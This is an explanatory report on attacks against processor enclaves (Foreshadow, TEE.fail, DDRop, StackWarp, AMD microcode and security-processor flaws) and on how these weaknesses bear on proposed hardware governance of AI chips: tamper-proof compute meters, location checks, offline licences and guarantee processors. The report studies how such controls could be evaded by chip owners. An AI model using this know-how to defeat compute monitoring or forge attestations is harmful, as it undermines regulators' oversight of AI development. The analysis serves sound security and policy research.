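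PowerDVD, a program that plays 4K Blu-ray discs, accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date because customers could not reasonably be expected to update their BIOS to watch a film. The SGX.Fail team ran it on an unpatched Skylake laptop chip, stole the attestation key with Foreshadow, an attack that had been public for four years, and used the key to obtain disc decryption keys.

Genkin and Garman observe that one attestation service had to satisfy two types of company. Quickly refusing attestation would have protected Secret Network but left many PowerDVD customers unable to watch their discs.

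### Did recovery work as designed?

Defenders of SGX have a reasonable case. Anjuna, a company that sells software for enclaves, quotes the original Foreshadow paper as saying that the attack "does not in any way undermine the architectural design" of SGX. The flaw was in how particular chips implemented that design. Intel could repair those chips with microcode and give them new keys without replacing the hardware, and the keys stolen with Foreshadow had long been invalid by 2020. A service need not stay exposed to a known flaw if it promptly refuses outdated machines. The SGAxe researchers also knew of no malicious use of their attack.

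The version number only shows that a machine has the fixes for known flaws. SGAxe stole keys from a machine with every available update, and ÆPIC Leak worked on up-to-date machines for at least eight months after Intel learned of it. Recovery also works much better for some uses than for others. New keys restore most of the value of an enclave that protects a password its owner can change, but a single successful attack can expose years of private transactions protected by one master key.

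### Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are newer designs that protect entire virtual machines from the cloud company. They suit cloud customers better because an existing operating system and its programs can run inside with few changes. But the protected machine still runs on ordinary cores, and according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, both designs share caches and other internal resources with the hypervisor.

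Most of the attacks in the table don't apply directly to TDX or AMD's chips. TDX reached servers only after Intel had fixed Foreshadow and MDS in hardware. AMD's chips never had the flaws behind Foreshadow and CacheOut, but SKYFALL, the 2026 attack on AMD's microtags, achieves a similar result.

Spectre-type attacks are harder to rule out because, as Randal warns, potentially any predictor can serve as a starting point. Ordinary side channels also remain. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXdown, in which a hypervisor runs a TDX machine one instruction at a time, and TDXRay, which reconstructed users' prompts to a language model from the cache lines the model's software accessed.

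There is less evidence about Arm. Its older design, TrustZone, separates protected software from ordinary software on the same cores, and its newer Confidential Compute Architecture protects virtual machines. None of the six attacks in the table targeted either design, but this does not show that Arm's enclaves are safer, because the researchers were studying SGX. Arm has formal proofs for some of its hardware, but they cover only Meltdown, not Spectre.

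Amazon's Nitro Enclaves avoid much of the sharing that exposed SGX enclaves to attackers on the same core. Each one is a small virtual machine with dedicated resources, no permanent storage and no network connection. Customers still have to trust Amazon's hypervisor.

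## Enclave flaws that do not depend on speculation

Other enclave flaws besides ÆPIC Leak need no transient execution. Enclaves also rely on the encryption of main memory, on hardware settings that the operating system can change, and on the signatures that protect the processor's microcode. Attackers have found weaknesses in all three. Some of these weaknesses affect both Intel and AMD processors because the two companies made the same compromise.

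### Deterministic memory encryption

Current Intel and AMD server chips encrypt enclave data in main memory deterministically, meaning the ciphertext (the encrypted form) depends only on the data, a secret key and the physical address. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that if an enclave writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, as long as the key hasn't changed.

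Suppose an enclave stores numbers from 0 to 3. Real ciphertexts are longer, but two characters are enough to show the problem.

| Number | Ciphertext at address 1,000 | Ciphertext at address 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7F | 3B |
| 1 | C2 | E0 |
| 2 | 19 | 58 |
| 3 | A4 | 91 |

An observer who can see the memory traffic but doesn't have the key first gets the enclave to store known numbers at address 1,000, and records the ciphertext for each in a dictionary. Later, the enclave stores three secret numbers at that address, one after another, and the observer sees C2, A4, C2. The observer looks these up and learns that the numbers are 1, 3 and 1. The observer has not broken the cipher, and would need a second dictionary for address 2,000.

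A dictionary works only if the data has few possible values. Nobody could list every possible 256-bit key, but programs often process a key in small pieces. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that CrossTalk attacked, the software multiplies a point on a curve by a secret random number k. To save time, it prepares a table with one entry for each possible value of a few bits, then looks up the entry for each piece of k. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of ciphertexts for the entries in such a table. They learned each piece of k by matching the ciphertext of the entry the software looked up. With four-bit pieces, the dictionary needs 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit k. The private key can then be computed from a single signature.

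Constant-time programming doesn't prevent this. If anything, it makes the ciphertexts easier to compare, because the program uses the same addresses every time and only the data differs. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code in a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor.

### What Intel and AMD gave up for larger memories

The original SGX, on laptops and desktops, was not vulnerable to such dictionaries. Its encryption also depended on a counter that changed with every write, so equal data produced a different ciphertext each time. For each line of memory, SGX stored an authentication code, a short value that reveals whether anyone has altered the line. A tree of further codes protected the counters, and the top of the tree stayed inside the processor, where an attacker could not reach it.

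The tree also ensured freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest data written to an address and not an older copy. Without it, an attacker can record an encrypted line with its authentication code and put both back later, and the old line passes the check because the code still matches it.

To verify one line, the processor may have to fetch a record from every level of the tree. If each record covers eight records below it, 128 MB of memory in 64-byte lines needs seven levels and 512 GB needs eleven. The records also take up memory. According to *SecScale* (2024), the slowdown limited enclaves to between 128 and 256 MB, which is enough for a few keys but not for a large database.

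Intel wanted the same enclave software to run on servers. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), Intel's own account of the work, describes a trade-off between performance and security in how much of the integrity tree to keep. Intel dropped the tree. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) puts the memory limit of the server version, Scalable SGX, at 512 GB, at least 2,000 times the earlier limit. AMD designed SEV for entire virtual machines and never used such a tree. Wilke describes a general trend in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP towards deterministic encryption without integrity or freshness.

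Intel later restored part of the protection. TDX has an optional cryptographic integrity mode that stores an authentication code for each 64-byte line (*TME-Box*, 2024). This detects altered data, but not old data that an attacker has put back in memory.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its socket. The first, Battering RAM, followed the 2024 attack BadRAM, in which a memory module reported a false size to the processor. Two addresses could then refer to the same memory location, and an attacker could use one to change data that the processor protected only under the other. Intel and AMD added startup checks for this. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses only later. This lets an attacker corrupt protected memory or replay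 its old contents, according to The Hacker News (2025).

WireTap only records memory traffic. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack extracted a machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. Both attacks targeted DDR4, an older generation of memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their method to the faster DDR5 in TEE.fail, published on October 28, 2025. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

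| Attack | Researchers | Memory | Products | Equipment | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Corruption and replay of protected memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Key that certifies Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

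The most valuable key in TEE.fail was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. Each server has its own, held in an enclave signed by Intel, and uses it to certify the keys that sign attestations. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave. Chuang and colleagues stole the key from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date, which let them certify their own attestation keys and sign false attestations for either technology.

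The recovery that followed Foreshadow would not work here. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine. The same encryption would protect any new key, so an attacker could steal it the same way.

Protecting that one enclave better would not be enough either. Secret Network, the blockchain that had exposed its master key through ÆPIC Leak, was vulnerable again. This time the researchers took a private key from the network's own enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing Intel's key.

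On AMD processors, a malicious hypervisor could once observe a virtual machine's ciphertexts using software alone. AMD's Zen 5 server chips can hide the ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but a device attached to the memory can still observe them. TEE.fail showed that such a device makes the same kind of attack possible again.

### How forged processor attestations undermined GPU attestation

AI services can run on Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) that have their own protected mode, Nvidia Confidential Computing. The GPU signs an attestation with its own key. A protected virtual machine on the main processor controls the GPU and sends it work, so a careful customer checks attestations from both the processor and the GPU.

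Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and presented it with a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer, without breaking the GPU's attestation key. They tested this on two applications that used dstack, Phala Network's tool for running software inside TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was the front end of a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any enclave protection.

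This worked because the GPU's statement shows only that a genuine GPU is in protected mode somewhere. The customer relies on software in the protected virtual machine to ask the right GPU for the statement and to send the work there. Once an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, the customer cannot be sure that the virtual machine exists.

Attestation over a network has a related weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied a protocol that combines attestation with TLS, the encryption used for secure web connections. A customer could check a legitimate server and still end up sending encrypted data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing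 system for WhatsApp was among the affected products.

### Old data that still decrypts correctly

TEE.fail exploited repeated ciphertexts. *DDRop*, disclosed in September 2026, exploited the lack of freshness with a device that makes selected writes to memory disappear (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

If a protected program overwrites "access allowed" with "access revoked" but the write never reaches memory, the next read of that address returns "access allowed". The old value still decrypts correctly, so the processor detects no error.

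On Intel's TDX, the researchers used lost writes to take control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach. They could then switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its data. They could also start a virtual machine containing a backdoor and replace its recorded fingerprint with that of a trusted one. TDX then signed a valid attestation containing the false fingerprint, so they didn't need to steal a key. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode prevents the attack on other customers but not the forged fingerprint.

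The device's parts cost $159, and it works at the memory's normal speed. The earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might have noticed.

### Physical attacks and the makers' threat models

A threat model states which attackers a product should withstand. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), issued on the day of publication, repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the company's threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

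This position is defensible for a well-guarded data centre. Few people can reach the servers, and locks and cameras may be more practical than slowing down every memory access. The companies also stated the limit before these attacks appeared.

But it is hard to reconcile with the main reason for buying the technology. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes enclaves as a way to keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute. The provider has physical access to every server it owns, so customers still have to trust whoever guards the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that technicians could install a device, someone could tamper with a server during delivery, or a government could compel access. Chuang and colleagues found a wider gap in blockchain networks, where anyone may join from any location if their machine passes attestation.

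Some blockchain projects have responded by checking that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026, so it also relies on an organisation to vouch for machines. These measures make home-built attacks much harder but offer little protection if the data centre's owner is the attacker.

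### Changing results instead of reading secrets

The makers cannot give the same answer to attacks that run entirely in software, because enclaves are supposed to withstand a malicious operating system or hypervisor. Several such attacks have broken integrity, meaning they changed what the protected program did.

Plundervolt, which researchers from Birmingham, Graz and KU Leuven published in December 2019, used a power-saving feature of Intel's Core processors that let the operating system lower the processor's voltage. If the voltage went slightly too low, some calculations inside an SGX enclave gave wrong results. Memory encryption and authentication didn't help, because the error occurred in the core before the data reached memory.

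A wrong result can reveal a key. Many programs calculate an RSA signature in two halves, one for each of two secret prime numbers, and then combine them. Suppose the product of the primes, which is public, is 77, the correct signature is 30, and an error in one half produces 44. The difference between the signatures is 14. The largest number that divides both 14 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. Real primes are hundreds of digits long, but a computer can still find the common divisor easily.

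Intel issued updates that let computer makers disable software control of the voltage, and attestation could then show whether it was disabled on a given machine. Owners who had used that control to make their laptops run cooler lost it.

CacheWarp, disclosed in November 2023 by researchers at CISPA and Graz, affected AMD's server processors. A cache often contains newer data than main memory, because the processor delays writing changes back. The x86 architecture has an instruction that discards the cache's contents without saving them, and a malicious hypervisor could use it to undo a protected virtual machine's recent writes, so the program continued with old values. The effect resembled DDRop's, but the attacker didn't need physical access to the server. The researchers used CacheWarp to log in without a password and gain administrator rights. AMD issued microcode for its third-generation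 EPYC chips but not for the first two generations, for which it had never promised integrity protection.

In January 2026, CISPA found another way to change a protected program. Programs keep return addresses and temporary data in an area called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer records the current position. AMD's cores contain a stack engine that speeds up changes to this register. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hypervisor could interfere with the engine and shift the pointer inside a protected virtual machine. The program then uses the wrong data or returns to the wrong place.

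According to CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), the attack uses a previously undocumented control bit and affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The team demonstrated it against the login program OpenSSH, the administrator tool sudo and RSA keys, without reading the virtual machine's memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026) lists microcode from October 2025 for some embedded server chips, so those fixes were ready more than two months before the announcement.

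Voltage settings, cache instructions and hidden control bits are ordinary tools for the software that manages a machine. They did little harm while everyone trusted that software. Intel and AMD then added enclaves that were supposed to be secure even against that software, but left some of its old controls in place.

### AMD's microcode signatures and root secret

A processor should accept only microcode signed by its maker. In February 2025, AMD and a Google security team disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how AMD processors check this signature. A signature normally covers a hash of the update. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second update with the same hash, so a signature cannot be transferred to different code. AMD had used a function that provides this protection only while its key is secret. Its processors all contained the same key, an example printed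 in a NIST publication.

Google's researchers could therefore construct microcode that AMD's processors accepted as genuine. In a harmless demonstration, they made the instruction for random numbers always return 4. An attacker needed full control of the host system, which a cloud company has. The flaw initially appeared to affect Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD later added Zen 5. The same bad choice of function and key had survived in several generations of otherwise quite different cores. AMD corrected the check with updates and let customers verify through attestation that a server had them.

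In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a more serious attack on third-generation EPYC processors. These chips contain a separate security processor that manages protected virtual machines and their attestations. The researchers ran their own code on it by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts its firmware. Weak access controls then let them read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

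AMD derives a different key for each firmware version, for much the same reason as Intel. But someone who has the original seed should be able to derive the keys for later versions too. A firmware update can fix the flaw on machines that nobody has attacked yet, but it cannot replace the seed, which is fixed in the hardware.

### Redirecting an address after the check

*Mior*, made public in September 2026, attacks AMD's SEV-SNP protection by rerouting data inside the chip. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the security processor must fill in this table before SEV-SNP can protect any virtual machine. A malicious host can send the security processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control instead of to memory. The security processor's checks then succeed even though the real table has not been prepared. This lets the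 hypervisor read and change protected virtual machines or forge their attestations without physical access.

Christopher Domas found a similar problem in much older AMD processors in August 2026. A processor first checks whether software may use a physical address, and the memory controller then translates that address into a location on a memory module. Antipov (2026) explains in *Используете ПК на процессоре AMD?* that Domas changed this translation while the computer was running, so that an address that had passed the check led to a different location, possibly in a protected area. This gave him access to memory reserved for the security processor and other areas hidden even from the kernel.

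The affected chips, AMD's families 15h and 16h, date mainly from the first half of the 2010s and predate SEV, so the attack did not target protected virtual machines. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the attacker must already have administrator rights. AMD will not issue a fix because it no longer supports these processors. Antipov writes that AMD confirmed the flaw, but the bulletin is more guarded and attributes the claim about the controller's settings to the researcher's report.

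Domas tested his method only on family 16h, so his results don't show that Zen processors have the same weakness. He chose that family partly because AMD had published a detailed description of its memory controller. AMD no longer publishes that information for Zen, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether those processors are vulnerable.

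## What governance logic must guarantee, and what a processor flaw would break

Governance logic for AI chips would use many of the same parts as an enclave, including attestation keys, signed firmware and a root of trust. But it would serve an outsider, such as a regulator or a foreign government, that wants to check or limit what the machine's owner does. The effect of a processor flaw depends on whether the logic checks the owner's activity, limits it or does both, and on how it does so.

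### The main proposals

A secure meter counts how much computation a chip performs. AI chips already count arithmetic operations, memory transfers and data sent to other chips, but these counters exist for debugging and the user can reset them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes meters that the owner cannot reset. The total has to survive a loss of power, so the chip might copy it to permanent memory once an hour and keep enough charge in reserve to save it again if the power fails. The chip signs the reported total with its private key, and a verifier uses the matching public key to check that the report came from that chip.

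In a location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signals have covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. A slow connection makes the result less precise, but a regulator can treat a chip as suspect if the delay doesn't rule out a forbidden location.

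An offline licence is a signed permission to perform a certain amount of computation. When the meter reaches that amount, the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets another licence. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice or on a different chip. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip each check the licence. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, they would add at most 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of Nvidia's H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether blocks this small leave enough room for protection against side channels and deliberate voltage disturbances.

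*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a more general system, flexHEG. Its guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and observes the data and instructions that pass through. It could certify that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce rules, which several governments might have to approve before they took effect. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting the guarantee processor in the network card, because data sent to other servers already passes through the card.

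### What exists so far

Location checks are the furthest along. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and relies on server data and communication delays.

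The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining such checks with physical inspections. It predicts that the checks would produce useful leads on smuggling at a feasible cost, but warns that they have significant shortcomings.

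| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure meters | Counters that the user can reset | Counters that the owner cannot reset or falsify |
| Location checks | Nvidia's software | Hardware versions with strong resistance to tampering |
| Offline licences | Intel On Demand, which sells access to extra chip features | Licences that limit computation on AI chips |
| Guarantee processor | Open-source security processors and a prototype that measures power | A complete system in a secure enclosure |

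*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most proposals for enforcement are still policy ideas rather than designs that engineers could build. Even with a manufacturer's full cooperation, integrated hardware would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that.

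### From AI chips to all computing devices

High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Extending governance logic from these chips to every chip would therefore multiply the number of chips with it by at least 400,000.

The extension would also change who is supervised. A few large companies own most of the chips used to train advanced models, and inspectors could visit their data centres. Nobody could inspect every phone and laptop, and monitoring them would mean monitoring the general public. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave US government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy objections and partly because of technical weaknesses.

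Cost is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a price increase of 1 to 2% in typical circumstances. The cost of sensors, a battery and a sealed enclosure might fall within that range for an expensive AI accelerator, but very probably not for a cheap phone. Flaws would also last longer in phones and routers that no longer receive updates.

The main proposers don't recommend this extension. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt ordinary chips and even gaming graphics cards, and the flexHEG proposal accepts that it could govern only the most computationally demanding AI work. They also acknowledge that this limit has a weakness, because cheaper hardware may eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

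### Integrity, secrecy and availability

Governance logic must guarantee integrity, secrecy and availability. Integrity means that nobody can alter its measurements, reports or rules. Secrecy means that signing keys and private workloads stay hidden. Availability means that lawful users can keep working. O'Gara and colleagues treat authentic reports as the main requirement and confidentiality as secondary.

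Meltdown and Spectre let an attacker read data but not write it, so they don't directly threaten a meter's integrity. Suppose a licence allows 1,000 units of computation and the meter has reached 940. An attacker could use either flaw to learn that number but not to change it, because the processor would discard the result of any transient instruction that tried to write a smaller one. The chip would still stop when the meter reached 1,000.

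A report of the meter's value is less secure because it relies on a secret key. The chip signs the message "chip 17, 940 units", and the verifier accepts it if the signature matches chip 17's public key. But the signature shows only that the signer had the private key. If that key has leaked, any computer can sign "chip 17, 300 units", and the verifier cannot tell that the report is false. Requiring a new random number from the verifier in each report would prevent the owner from resending an old one, but someone with the key could sign the new number too. The meter would still be correct, but nobody outside could rely on a report of its value. "Foreshadow" describes much the same attack on SGX, in which quotes were signed for enclaves that did not exist.

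Location checks have the same weakness. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if an owner can copy a chip's private key, another device can respond in the chip's place.

A licensing scheme should withstand a flaw that leaks the chip's memory better than a reporting scheme would, because it depends much less on secrets in the chip. The licence provider signs licences with a private key that never enters the chip, and the chip needs only the public key to check them. An attacker who read everything in the chip's memory would therefore learn nothing that helped to forge a licence. However, the provider has to protect its private key, because anyone who stole it could issue licences for every chip that accepts licences signed with it.

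Licensing also depends on the chip carrying out the check correctly, and some processor flaws change data or results. GhostWrite could overwrite a meter kept in ordinary memory, and voltage faults like Plundervolt's could make a signature check give the wrong answer. A meter would survive Meltdown and Spectre, but it might not survive every flaw that a family of chips could share.

Meltdown and Spectre threaten secrecy more directly than the other needs. To check how a company trains a model, a guarantee processor may have access to the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and an auditor's confidential tests. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing such data might require compromising only one device, while evading a licensing scheme might require compromising thousands or millions. Replacing a leaked key restores trust in later reports but can't undo the theft of a model. O'Gara and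 colleagues therefore warn against giving the monitor more access to the chip than it needs.

A flaw reduces availability mainly through the response to it. If a verifier rejects every chip that might have leaked its key, lawful owners have to wait for new keys. People who used SGX to watch films faced the same problem.

Protection against tampering can interrupt work too. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 AI chips, or about nine a day. If the tamper sensor on each chip raised one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have more than four extra interruptions a day. If each alarm permanently disabled its chip, Meta would lose about 1,600 chips a year.

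### One key per chip or one key for a product line

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many chips share it. Suppose a regulator receives signed reports from 100,000 chips of the same model, about as many as Nvidia's location software covers. If they all share one key, someone who extracts it from a single chip could forge reports from any of them.

| | Each chip has its own key | All chips share a key |
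|---|---|---|
| Chips whose reports the thief can forge | 1 | 100,000 |
| Thefts needed to forge reports for all the chips | 100,000 | 1 |
| Other chips that need a new key if the regulator rejects the stolen one | 0 | 99,999 |

If chips share a key, a thief who steals it can forge reports even for chips that belong to other companies. The regulator then has to choose between accepting possible forgeries and rejecting every report from that product line. AMD's microcode check showed the danger of putting the same key in every processor.

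Separate keys limit the damage from one theft, but they don't remove the flaw that made it possible. All 100,000 chips have the same circuits, so a method that works on one will probably work on the others. If a laboratory needs two days to extract each key, the whole fleet would take almost 550 years. If a program can extract a key in an hour, an owner can run it on all the chips at once and have every key within that hour. Separate keys are therefore a strong defence against laboratory attacks but a much weaker one against transient execution attacks.

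Manufacturers may also use one key to certify many others. A thief who steals that key, as in TEE.fail, can certify new keys. O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing the public key of each genuine chip in a registry. A regulator could then reject newly invented keys, but a key copied from a registered chip would still pass.

### When the owner is the adversary

In 2018, computer owners were the potential victims of Meltdown and Spectre, so they had good reason to install the updates. The owner of a governed chip might benefit from a flaw, for example by training a larger model than an agreement allows. This owner has physical access to the chip, controls the software around it and can experiment for months. Owners who find a weakness have no reason to report it and may decline a patch that fixes it.

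Under the flexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor could stop the AI chip from working unless the owner regularly installs new firmware, perhaps every three months. This is only a partial answer, because the owner could still delay a fix for up to three months and might have used the flaw for years before anyone else discovered it. The update would also have to replace any keys that could have leaked. But a faulty compulsory update could stop many lawful users at once. In January 2018, Intel asked computer makers to hold back microcode that caused restarts, which would be difficult if chips required the latest update.

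Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute, the feasibility study of April 2026, divides possible attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial companies want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They would mostly look for weak firmware or errors in the licence check, which signed firmware and a sound root of trust could largely prevent.
- Well-resourced groups without state backing could also measure a chip's power consumption or disturb its voltage, using equipment on general sale. They would attack selected chips, not whole fleets.
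- States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, so the more serious danger is a backdoor that a state inserts during design or manufacture, which would affect the entire production run.

The study concludes that governance logic need not withstand every attack. Evading it should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying, while an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The study compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

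A flaw like Spectre fits poorly into these tiers, which assume that the most powerful attacks require expensive work on each chip. A transient execution attack can take great expertise to discover, but anyone can copy the resulting program. A company in the lowest tier could then use a method that only a state had the skill to develop. Running the program would also leave no physical trace, so inspectors looking for tampering would not detect the attack.

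Petrie and Aarne require their system to resist all attacks that don't involve opening the hardware, because an attacker could repeat those on a large scale. They also warn that a state might exploit a single flaw in the guarantee logic across all its chips.

Some chip owners want to avoid discovery, while others don't care. Companies under domestic law usually have to hide cheating from their own staff as well as from inspectors. This gives some protection, but staff may take part, as dozens of Volkswagen employees did when they helped rig the company's emissions tests. A country that openly abandons a treaty has no reason to worry that inspectors will find a broken seal. To restrict such a country, the chip would have to disable itself before the owner could remove the controls.

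### How the proposers answer these objections

One answer is to publish the design. A guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, and Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from open-source security processors such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Outside experts could examine the design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. The system could also run each check on three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result.

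This would help against backdoors and ordinary design errors, and it would give researchers a better chance of finding leaks early, though it would not guarantee that they did. The open-source BOOM core was vulnerable to Spectre even though anyone could read its design. A majority vote would not detect a leak either, because three processors can all give the correct result while revealing a key.

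O'Gara and colleagues attribute Spectre and Meltdown to "leaky abstractions", meaning behaviour in one layer of a system affects another in ways designers did not expect. They recommend testing the layers together or proving mathematically that certain kinds of leak cannot occur. Such proofs are much more realistic for a small guarantee processor than for a whole AI chip.

Tamper protection is another answer. A fine conductive mesh around the hardware can detect drilling or cutting, and the device can then erase its keys or disable the chip. Banks and governments have long used similar protection for small security devices, but AI chips are harder to enclose because some produce 1,200 watts of heat. In 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures. Enclosing the memory as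 well could make memory attacks like TEE.fail much harder, but an enclosure cannot stop an attack by a program that the owner is allowed to run.

The proposers also argue that governance logic can be useful without being unbreakable, as long as evasion is costly and risky enough to deter most owners. Petrie and Aarne compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations more expensive despite imperfect verification. This is a discouraging example, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing. Their broader point is still reasonable, because a smuggler who needs a specialist to modify every chip may find the business unprofitable even if each modification succeeds.

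O'Gara and colleagues add that AI chips last only about three years and that each new generation could fix the flaws of the last, forcing attackers to keep starting again. They also recommend varied designs, so that one attack would work on only a fraction of chips. Variety should help, but the history of ordinary processors gives less reason to count on regular replacement. Intel carried the Downfall flaw through several generations because it did not know about it. If a chip's owner discovered a flaw and kept it secret, it could likewise persist in new generations, and the owner could keep exploiting it.

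### Power measurements as a check on the owner

Side channels can also help a verifier. Software under the owner's control normally reads an AI chip's built-in measurements, so the owner could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead put a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Different kinds of work draw power in different patterns, which the probe can record without relying on the chip's software or a signing key in the chip.

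Researchers recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen before. This accuracy applies when owners aren't trying to hide anything. The classifier was less reliable at detecting some deliberately disguised training, though adding examples of disguised work and a further test improved detection considerably.

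At a 3% error rate, the classifier would mislabel about 518 of the 17,280 five-second periods in a day of continuous monitoring. A verifier should therefore look for a consistent pattern over many samples before accusing anyone.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so the method may need adjustment for other chip models and large clusters. A regulator would also need physical access to the machines and a way to stop the owner from interfering with the probe. Owners have reason to be cautious about granting access, because researchers have used power and electromagnetic measurements to recover the structure and weights of AI models.

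## Which weaknesses governance logic would inherit from where it is placed

The owner of a governed device controls most of the software on it, and may be able to attack the governance logic through anything it shares with that software. Designers could run the logic on the main core alongside the owner's programs, either as ordinary firmware or in an enclave. They could also run it on a separate security processor on the same chip, or on a separate chip in a protected enclosure. Moving the logic off the main core avoids most transient execution flaws, but moving it off the chip makes it harder to observe what the owner is computing.

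| Placement | Shared with the owner's software | Flaws that carry over | Added hardware and slowdown | Access to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the main core | Core, caches, predictors, memory | All transient execution flaws, firmware bugs | Almost none | Whatever the main core can read |
| Enclave on the main core | Core, caches, predictors, memory | Most transient execution flaws, weak memory encryption, interference by the operating system | No new chip, some slowdown | Only the work that the owner runs through it |
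| Security processor on the same chip | Power supply, internal connections, sometimes memory | Voltage faults, faulty access controls, its own firmware bugs | Under 1% of the chip's area in one design, but years of development | The chip's internal state |
| Separate chip in an enclosure | Data links | False or missing input, physical attacks, its own firmware bugs | An extra chip, an enclosure and encryption | Data that passes through it |

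### Staying on the main core

Firmware is the cheapest place to put governance logic because makers can add it to existing devices with an update. Secure Boot helps stop an owner from replacing that firmware by letting the device run only firmware its maker has signed. Rollback protection rejects old versions with known flaws. But Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access can disturb a chip's voltage while it checks the signature, which may make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware.

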